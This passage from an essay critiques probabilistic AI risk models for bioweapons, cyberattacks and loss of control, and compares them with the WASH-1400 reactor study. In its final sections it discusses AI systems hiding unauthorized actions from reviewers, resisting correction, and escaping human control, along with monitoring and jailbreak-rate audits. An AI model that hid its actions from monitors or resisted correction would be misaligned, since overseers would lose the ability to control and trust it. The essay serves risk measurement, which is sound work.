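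| Model | Is each input's source listed? | Are ranges given? | Results for different groups of estimators? | Is a prior replaced by a rival one? | Rerun with the data removed? | Public code or calculator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Reasoning for each premise | For the total only | Yes, in separately published reviews | Yes, with low and high values, and with reviewers' values | No data enter the formula | Not found |
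| Righetti | Yes, except for details withheld as sensitive | Yes | Author, experts, superforecasters | Yes, with reviewers' values | Not found | Calculator |
| Barrett et al. | In full for one of nine scenarios | Yes | Human and simulated experts, for one of nine scenarios | Uplift only, for one of nine scenarios | Not found | Promised in the paper |
| Halstead and Righetti | Yes | Yes | Authors, experts, superforecasters | Capability and willingness, but not damage | Not found | Spreadsheet of past worm damage; code not found |
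| Kim and Potluri | Yes for casualties and attempts, partly for success rates | Not found | A program and two human raters | Success rates only | Not found | Code on request |

The column on removing the data has the fewest entries. In a Bayesian analysis, a modeler can measure how much the data contributed by removing the record of past events and seeing how far the result moves back toward the prior. Models that only sample forward have no such record in their formula, so this test doesn't apply to them.

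Modelers can get similar information by questioning the same people before and after they see new evidence, as Parry and colleagues did with the laboratory trial. Halstead and Righetti came close to doing this for worms. They ran a second wave of their survey partly so that respondents could consider a report by Anthropic on the misuse of its models in cyberattacks. But comparing the two waves can't isolate the report's effect, because Halstead and Righetti also lengthened the period in the questions from three months to 12, and the number of experts who answered fell from eight to four. A respondent who sees a constant 10% chance every three months would give 34% for a year without having learned anything.

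### Ranges and distribution shapes

A wide range shows how much doubt the estimators expressed, but not how much the result would change if other people had supplied the inputs. For some inputs in Righetti's model, two reviewers gave 90% ranges that did not overlap. At least one of those ranges must miss the true value, although each reviewer had allowed only a 10% chance of that.

The way modelers combine ranges can also hide disagreement. For a group's range, Righetti uses the median of the reviewers' lower ends and the median of their upper ends. Suppose three reviewers give ranges of 0.01–0.1%, 0.2–2% and 4–40%. The group's range is then 0.2–2%, the same as the middle reviewer's. Barrett et al. instead use the distribution of one randomly chosen expert in each simulation run. If the three reviewers' distributions are lognormal, that method gives a 90% range of about 0.015% to 26%, which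 includes the disagreement among them.

Changing the shape of a distribution usually doesn't move its center, and it didn't when Halstead and Righetti fitted a different shape to the same judged percentiles. The test would be more informative in Righetti's review, where reviewers gave only a 5th and a 95th percentile for each input and the survey form filled in the rest with a lognormal distribution by default. For a range of 0.1% to 4%, the lognormal puts the median at 0.6%, while a symmetric distribution would put it at about 2%, more than three times as high. The choice of shape matters less for the reviewers' final estimates of the overall risk, because they gave those medians themselves.

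Kim and Potluri call their method robust because a deviation of about 10% in the step probabilities changes the score by only about 1%. This is roughly true of a procedure with two steps, where one probability is 10% too high and the other 10% too low:

1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

If 10 of 20 steps are 10% too high and the other 10 are 10% too low, the combined error factor is 0.99 to the power of 10, or about 0.90. The result is then about 10% too low, even though the individual errors balance.

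### Rankings and varied inputs

Rankings of factors, such as the Shapley values and Borgonovo indices in Barrett et al., don't show where the input values came from. Righetti tests some judgments more directly by varying science graduates' ability to make a virus and their willingness to try. Median deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only their ability rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one per million. If both rise, deaths exceed 100,000, an interaction that changing one input at a time would have missed.

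The charts of these results cover only science graduates, though. They don't show the effect of varying the willingness of biologists with doctorates, the largest source of uncertainty in the baseline, so they are more useful for questioning the AI scenario than for questioning the baseline.

### Panels that share a briefing

Comparing panels comes closest to a test of prior sensitivity, because it replaces one set of judgments with another that people actually hold. The usefulness of the comparison depends on what the panels saw before they answered.

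Righetti's 11 reviewers read a draft that explained his reasoning and entered their own values for each input. The form then showed them what the model implied before asking for their overall estimates. Later they received a summary of the group's answers and could revise their own, and Righetti alerted reviewers whose answers contained clear errors or inconsistencies. These steps may well have improved the estimates, but they also gave reviewers several opportunities to move toward Righetti's figures or one another's.

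He acknowledges the risk of anchoring in the main text but not in the abstract, where he writes that the review "found similar medians". A reader could easily mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

Halstead and Righetti took more care over this by giving their respondents a 16-page version of the report without the authors' probability estimates or the reasons for them. But some of the experts had commented on earlier drafts, and all respondents worked from the same description of the threat. The calculation for every group also used the authors' damage range. Agreement on the size of the risk therefore comes partly from these shared inputs, whereas the large disagreements over willingness arose despite the shared briefing.

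In future surveys, Halstead and Righetti would prefer to show respondents the full report, including their own estimates, because this would make disagreements easier to understand. It would also make agreement less informative. They could avoid this problem by asking for one answer before respondents see the estimates and another afterward. The difference would show how much the reasoning and numbers had changed respondents' answers, but not how much of the change came from persuasion and how much from anchoring.

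In Barrett et al., the human and simulated experts both started from the authors' baseline, so comparing them tests only the estimates of uplift. If the baseline were ten times too high, both panels' estimates of total losses could be too high. The human expert who gave a value far below the baseline may have disagreed with it rather than ignored it.

Each baseline had only one reviewer. Barrett et al. suggest that several experts could avoid anchoring in future by building their own models and then trying to reach a consensus. This would take more work, but it would test the choice of steps and factors, which a reviewer of a finished model may not question.

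The two raters in Kim and Potluri put the chance of success for anthrax 14 times higher than the program did. Kim and Potluri nevertheless write that the comparison indirectly supports their method and also shows the limits of its assumptions. They don't say how large a disagreement would have counted against the method.

Reading an author's numbers doesn't always lead reviewers to agree. Carlsmith's reviewers had his report, and their totals still differed by a factor of more than three million. Anchoring may be stronger when reviewers have no firm view of an input beforehand. None of these studies tested that by randomly choosing which respondents saw the estimates.

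### A checklist for Bayesian analyses

*Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (Kruschke, 2021) lists what authors should include when they publish a Bayesian analysis. They should explain the model, justify its priors, describe the computation, and report the posterior. If they base a decision on the results, they should give the criteria for it. They should also show how the results change under other reasonable priors, and publish enough for others to reproduce the work.

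The items about priors apply even to a model that never updates on data, because such a model only draws samples from the distributions its authors put in, and its results depend entirely on them. The items about the posterior don't apply to it. All five publications explain their models, and most give ranges. They most often omit tests of alternative values for inputs the authors assumed, and the files needed to repeat the calculation. Halstead and Righetti, for example, report no results using another group's damage range, although the whole estimate is proportional to damage.

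Righetti's calculator partly fills both gaps, since readers can enter their own values and see the new result. But it doesn't replace a published test, because readers have to know which values are disputable and what the defensible alternatives are, and most will know less about this than the author does.

Another item on the checklist is a prior predictive check, in which modelers ask what records their priors would lead them to expect. Some of the models include something similar. Barrett et al. compare their ransom total with reported payments, and Halstead and Righetti compare their results with past worm attacks. The values in Righetti allow another such check, on the number of people who try to make a virus each year, whether or not they succeed:

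(150,000 × 0.3 + 20 million × 0.03 + 200 million × 0.01) ÷ 1 million ≈ 2.6 attempts a year

Righetti's model assumes 2.6 attempts a year, or nearly 80 in 30 years. The weapons database that Righetti uses lists only 13 cases over a similar period. Both figures can be right only if about five in six attempts are missing from the database, which is possible. The assumption matters little for the baseline, because about three-quarters of the attempts come from people without science degrees, who rarely succeed. It matters more in the AI scenario, where their success rate rises tenfold.

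### Whether the warnings reach the abstract

Barrett et al. give one of the clearest warnings. In the executive summary, they recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this time, and in the results section, they tell readers not to treat the figures as forecasts. The abstract lists deployment decisions and risk thresholds among the intended uses of such modeling but says only that the estimates "carry significant uncertainty", so someone who reads the abstract alone will miss the recommendation against using the exact numbers yet.

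Barrett et al. consider the results more useful for comparisons and for the direction of change. But even the direction can mislead. In two scenarios, expected losses fell partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges.

Righetti's abstract mentions high uncertainty but gives the rise from 0.15% to 1.0% without ranges. Readers learn only from the executive summary that the 90% range for the AI scenario starts at 0.15%, the same as the baseline median. Kim and Potluri advise readers in their limitations section to treat scores as order-of-magnitude estimates. In their results, they give the yearly total for sarin as 568.17 casualties and suggest comparing such totals with statistics like the 44,534 deaths in motor vehicle traffic. The two decimal places and the comparison with counted deaths make the score look more like a measurement.

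In their abstract, Halstead and Righetti mention the small sample and the fragmentary evidence, and they state the AI capability on which the results depend. They also report that respondents' median estimate of total yearly damage rose to "tens of billions of dollars", but they leave out their judgment that the respondents' direct damage estimates were implausibly high. In his abstract, Carlsmith calls his probabilities rough and subjective, and he gives both the original 5% and the later figure of more than 10%. Quoting only the 5% omits a correction that appears in the same paragraph.

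### How the figures are cited afterwards

Figures can change even within one document. Righetti's abstract equates about $100 billion a year with 12,000 additional deaths. The conclusion gives the same amount for 14,000 deaths, which is the total rather than the increase. The upper end of the range for those deaths also falls from 305,000 to 250,000. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, but a later author could copy either version.

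Citations also tend to leave out an estimate's range and method. In his literature review, Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts estimated a 50% likelihood of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years, but he doesn't give the spread of their answers in that passage. This is normal in a literature review, and most people will probably see the newer AI estimates cited this way too.

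One dataset puts the losses from the SoBig and MyDoom worms at $65 billion and $67 billion. Halstead and Righetti found that many of the dataset's figures came from media sites, company blogs and consultancies, with no explanation of how they were calculated. They think both losses are substantially overestimated. They estimate that NotPetya, perhaps the most damaging worm attack ever, caused about $10 billion in damage.

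Conditional estimates are especially easy to misquote. Halstead and Righetti's estimate of $1–10 billion a year applies only if AI reaches the level of exploit development they stipulate and is available without safeguards. The median expert in their survey expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029.

Those forecasts came before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was much better at developing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late. When they wrote the report, they did not consider the condition met, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. Their damage estimate did not change, but the condition attached to it now looks much closer to being met, so the $1–10 billion figure is best cited with that condition and the survey date.

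## The nuclear precedent and the data AI models lack

SaferAI defends models that rest largely on judgment by pointing out that nuclear risk assessment began the same way. In 1975, the NRC published WASH-1400, the first full calculation of how likely reactor accidents are and how much harm they would do. Critics attacked its numbers, and the NRC partly withdrew its support in 1979, but regulators now use the method routinely. SaferAI describes its nine cyberattack models as a similar first attempt. It argues that even rough numbers make assumptions easier to criticize and can reveal overlooked dangers.

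The history supports part of this argument, since WASH-1400 contained a great deal of judgment and later work improved on it. But its engineers had failure records for many inputs from the start, and those records kept growing.

### Where the reactor numbers came from

*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes two decades of failed attempts before 1972 to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident. In the 1950s, some experts refused to give the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, any figure, because it would suggest that someone could know the probability. In the 1960s, a contractor gave estimates from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion a year, the lowest of which implies that a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between major accidents.

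Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led the WASH-1400 team of more than 50 people. The NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* puts the study's cost at $3 million over three years. (SaferAI's expert elicitation for one cyberattack scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.) The team used fault trees, which trace a failure back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. For example, an emergency cooling system might fail if both of its pumps break or if one valve sticks. An analyst who knows the failure rates of the pumps and the valve, and how they connect, can calculate the probability that the whole system fails without ever having seen it fail.

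The NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) shows where those rates came from. The team gathered figures from the US military, NASA, general industry and nuclear plants. Plants had reported about 700 failures and anomalies in 1972, and the team kept 303 safety-related failures at the 17 plants that had operated all year. It then divided failures by time in service:

failure rate = failures ÷ (plants × components per plant × hours)

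If each of the 17 plants had 10 pumps of one type, the pumps would accumulate about 1.5 million pump-hours in a year. Three failures in that year would imply a rate of two per million hours.

The failure rates from plants were observed frequencies, and the military and industrial rates were reference-class figures. The team used judgment to combine them. The sources often differed by a factor of 10 or more, so analysts drew a range that covered about 90% of the figures, decided how much weight to give each source, and rounded the range's endpoints. For diesel generators failing to start, the range was one in 100 to one in 10 attempts. The team also complained that plants had kept their records with little thought for statistical analysis, a complaint AI risk modelers now make about incident reports.

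### Why the regulator partly withdrew its support

After criticism from Congress, the NRC asked seven outside experts to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found that the study team could not have reached any quantitative conclusions without subjective probabilities. They accepted these for steps that engineers had experience with, but were more worried about steps that engineers had no experience with, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. They also noted that nobody had supplied a subjective probability for a core melt as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents, by contrast, did give a subjective probability for a whole outcome when they estimated the yearly risk of an epidemic directly.

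The reviewers' harshest criticism concerned failures with a common cause. Operators shut down a reactor by inserting control rods, and tests had put the chance that a single rod fails at one in 10,000. If three neighboring rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a trillion. If one failure in 100 affects all three, the chance is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two results, one in a billion. The ordinary average would have been one in two million, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The combined figure depended mostly on an assumption about how failures are related, even though the single-rod rate came from data.

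They could not tell whether the overall probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were sure that its stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small. They also found the calculations so hard to follow that outsiders could barely review them. Putting numbers on the assumptions was therefore not enough to make them easy to criticize, which is what SaferAI hopes quantification will do. The team would also have had to label clearly which numbers were measurements and which were opinions.

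The nuclear industry was more favorable. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the Electric Power Research Institute, argued that the results were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

In January 1979, the NRC accepted the reviewers' findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, which had understated the uncertainties, and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. Its 1975 press release had put the yearly chance of fatal injury from a reactor accident at one in five billion for a person living near a plant. But the NRC told its staff to keep using the parts of the study where the data were adequate, and it supported wider use of the method. A staff survey had found only three regulatory uses of the study that needed reconsideration.

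### How failure records changed the estimates

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread their instruments. WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important sources of risk, though not this exact sequence. The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers and revived interest in its method, but it hardly tested the estimate of overall probability, because a single accident is compatible with a wide range of rates.

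The individual rates were easier to test. Lewis and colleagues described one case, a rapid-shutdown system that a test had found inoperable. It was the only such failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, a broken system would stay unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that it is broken when operators need it is:

1/659 a year × 2/52 of a year ≈ 0.006%

This was four to five times the figure in WASH-1400. One failure is little evidence, but the number of reactor-years was known, and anyone could repeat the calculation as reactors accumulated more operating experience.

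In 1990, the NRC published a new study of five plants that used more than 15 years of additional data. According to Bartel, its results were similar to those of WASH-1400 but showed the plants were safer. Robert Budnitz, one of the 1978 reviewers, later said the original accident frequencies were more or less right and attributed the errors to a lack of data or experiments.

Engineers still update the rates. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* extends the US figures through 2020. The laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* lists what the figures cover, including pumps that fail to start and equipment that is out of service for maintenance. Performance has generally improved since the 1980s and early 1990s, so the oldest rates would now be misleading. But the change was slow enough that several years of records can describe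 the equipment in use.

### How much work the model can do

The critic who questioned SaferAI's use of decomposition also questioned the nuclear comparison, arguing that the model contributes much more to risk estimates in nuclear safety than in cybersecurity or loss of control. SaferAI's modelers agreed about loss of control, where they are pursuing a more qualitative approach. They were less sure that the criticism applied to cyberattacks, which are messy but follow routes that modelers can describe.

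The fault tree for a cooling system illustrates the critic's point. The plant's design largely determines how component failures combine, so a modeler can use well-measured failure rates to calculate a probability that nobody could observe. Multiplying the number of criminals, attempts, success rates and damage adds much less information. Those four inputs already contain most of what the modeler knows, so if they are guesses, the product is too.

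Failures of reactor components are also easy to count, because engineers agree on what a failed pump is and know how many pumps are running. Installing a backup pump doesn't change how the first one works, whereas criminals respond to defenses and don't report their failed attempts.

### What modelers can count in cybersecurity

Reported losses are the nearest equivalent to a failure record. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites 859,532 complaints to the FBI in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion. It treats this as a lower bound and estimates the worldwide yearly cost of cybercrime at $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate combines a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals, and security spending. It is 30 times the FBI figure partly because it covers the whole world and includes the cost of defense. Neither total shows how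 many attacks failed or how many involved AI.

Vulnerability counts measure something further from harm. One group of AI agents cited in the paper has found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Such discoveries raise the number of known flaws without any additional attacks, and they may prevent attacks if developers fix the flaws in time. The share of known flaws that attackers exploit is hard to interpret for the same reason. If attackers exploit 20 of 1,000 known flaws, the share is 2%. If AI helps researchers find another 1,000 and attackers still exploit only 20, the share falls to 1%. The share also doesn't measure how often attackers use each flaw or what the attacks cost.

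Attacks on simulated networks come closer to a component test, because researchers can repeat them under fixed conditions and count the successes. The paper compiles results from a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise.

| AI system | Release | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
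| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o had a tenth of the others' computing budget. With only 10 attempts each, the 95% intervals are wide, about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview. More attempts would narrow them, but AI systems change faster than reactor pumps, so a success rate averaged over several years would not describe any system that attackers actually use. In the five months from November to April, the best result rose from no full attacks to six in ten attempts.

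A modeler also has to decide how a simulated success relates to a real one. For mid-level criminal groups, multiplying the step probabilities from Barrett et al.'s ransomware model gives about an 8% chance of success, while Mythos Preview completed 60% of its simulated attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the simulated results in its damage estimate. The first figure describes human criminals attacking real companies and the second an AI agent working through a test network, so the sevenfold gap doesn't show that either is wrong. But choosing between them is a judgment that greatly affects the damage estimate.

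Tests on the simulated network can still reveal weak assumptions. The AI agents had the most trouble moving between machines and sending data out. Barrett et al. put the success rate for sending data out at 85% and did not ask the experts how AI would change it. Repeated tests against realistic defenses could show whether that step deserves more attention, at least for attacks that AI agents carry out largely on their own.

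### A dollar estimate built on these data

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that public access to a system like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime if defenders did not use AI. Its inputs are stipulated values, which it calls "author-calibrated priors". They include the split of the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, which was chosen so that the parts add up to the total.

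The paper claims only that the added harm would exceed $1 billion a year, a reference figure from a California law on AI catastrophes. This conclusion holds up fairly well. Using the lowest baseline, $100 billion, reduces the estimate from $67.9 billion to $13.6 billion. If defensive AI also canceled all the added harm from less skilled attackers, who account for 73% of it, about $3.7 billion would remain. The conclusion would then fail only if the assumed effect of AI on the remaining attacks were also nearly four times too high. That effect is itself a judgment, but the conclusion has much more room for error than the single estimate suggests.

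Some of the inputs that are easiest to count concern a developer's safeguards. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, restrictions on access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9). Auditors could test how often identity checks accept a false customer, how often users get around a model's refusals, and how often monitoring misses an attack. As in pump tests, the tester knows the number of attempts and can define failure in advance. The paper currently assumes these rates and says that public data may not exist for all of them. Attackers would also look for methods the auditors hadn't tried.

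SaferAI wants to rely less on benchmarks, and its modelers say that using only two is probably the main limitation of their current approach. AI systems now solve about 93% of one of them, Cybench, which leaves it little room to measure further progress. The modelers are working on adding results from simulated networks, analysis of transcripts, and incident trackers. Simulated networks could supply success rates for individual steps, and transcripts could show where attempts go wrong. Only incident data could show whether predicted losses occur, and SaferAI has not yet validated its models against such data. New reporting duties in the European Union and California may help, particularly if reports record whether attackers used AI.

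### Why biology offers fewer checks

Yearly loss figures should eventually reveal a very large error in a ransomware model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the same formula to biological attacks but finds too little evidence to set a numerical limit. It gives no values for the number of attacks or the harm each would cause. Without a series of outcomes to compare them against, even carefully chosen numbers in such a model remain expert priors.

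Some individual steps are measurable. The laboratory uplift trial counted successes and failures on defined tasks, much as engineers count failed pumps. But according to the paper, most tests of AI systems cover planning and other knowledge-based work, and researchers have no agreed tests for the later stages of an attack, where the potential consequences are greatest.

Measuring one step of a model precisely may barely narrow the range of its final estimate. In Righetti's baseline, laboratory ability accounts for about 15% of the variance for biologists with doctorates. If a trial measured that ability exactly, the range would shrink by only about 8% on a logarithmic scale, because √0.85 is about 0.92. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how many people would try, which can't be measured in a laboratory.

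### What a count could say about catastrophe

There are no AI takeovers to count. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem with core melts, so they studied smaller failures that might lead to a melt. Lewis and colleagues recommended analyzing these precursors as they occurred. An AI developer could count the serious unauthorized actions its deployed systems take per million tasks and measure how often monitoring catches them. If reviewers checked 100,000 randomly chosen tasks and found no such action, the true rate across all the tasks they sampled from would probably be below three in 100,000.

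That bound would apply to current systems doing their current work. It would be weaker evidence about a more capable successor, and it would be unreliable if a system could hide its actions from the reviewers. The count could inform estimates for Carlsmith's premises about whether AI systems seek power in unintended ways, but not for his premise that humanity then fails to regain control.

The closest available data for that later step would come from history. Researchers could list serious accidents in other technologies and count how often governments acted in time to prevent a larger one. People would still disagree about whether a nuclear accident or a pandemic resembles an AI system that resists correction, but this reference-class figure would at least replace the handful of examples that Carlsmith and his reviewers chose to support their estimates.
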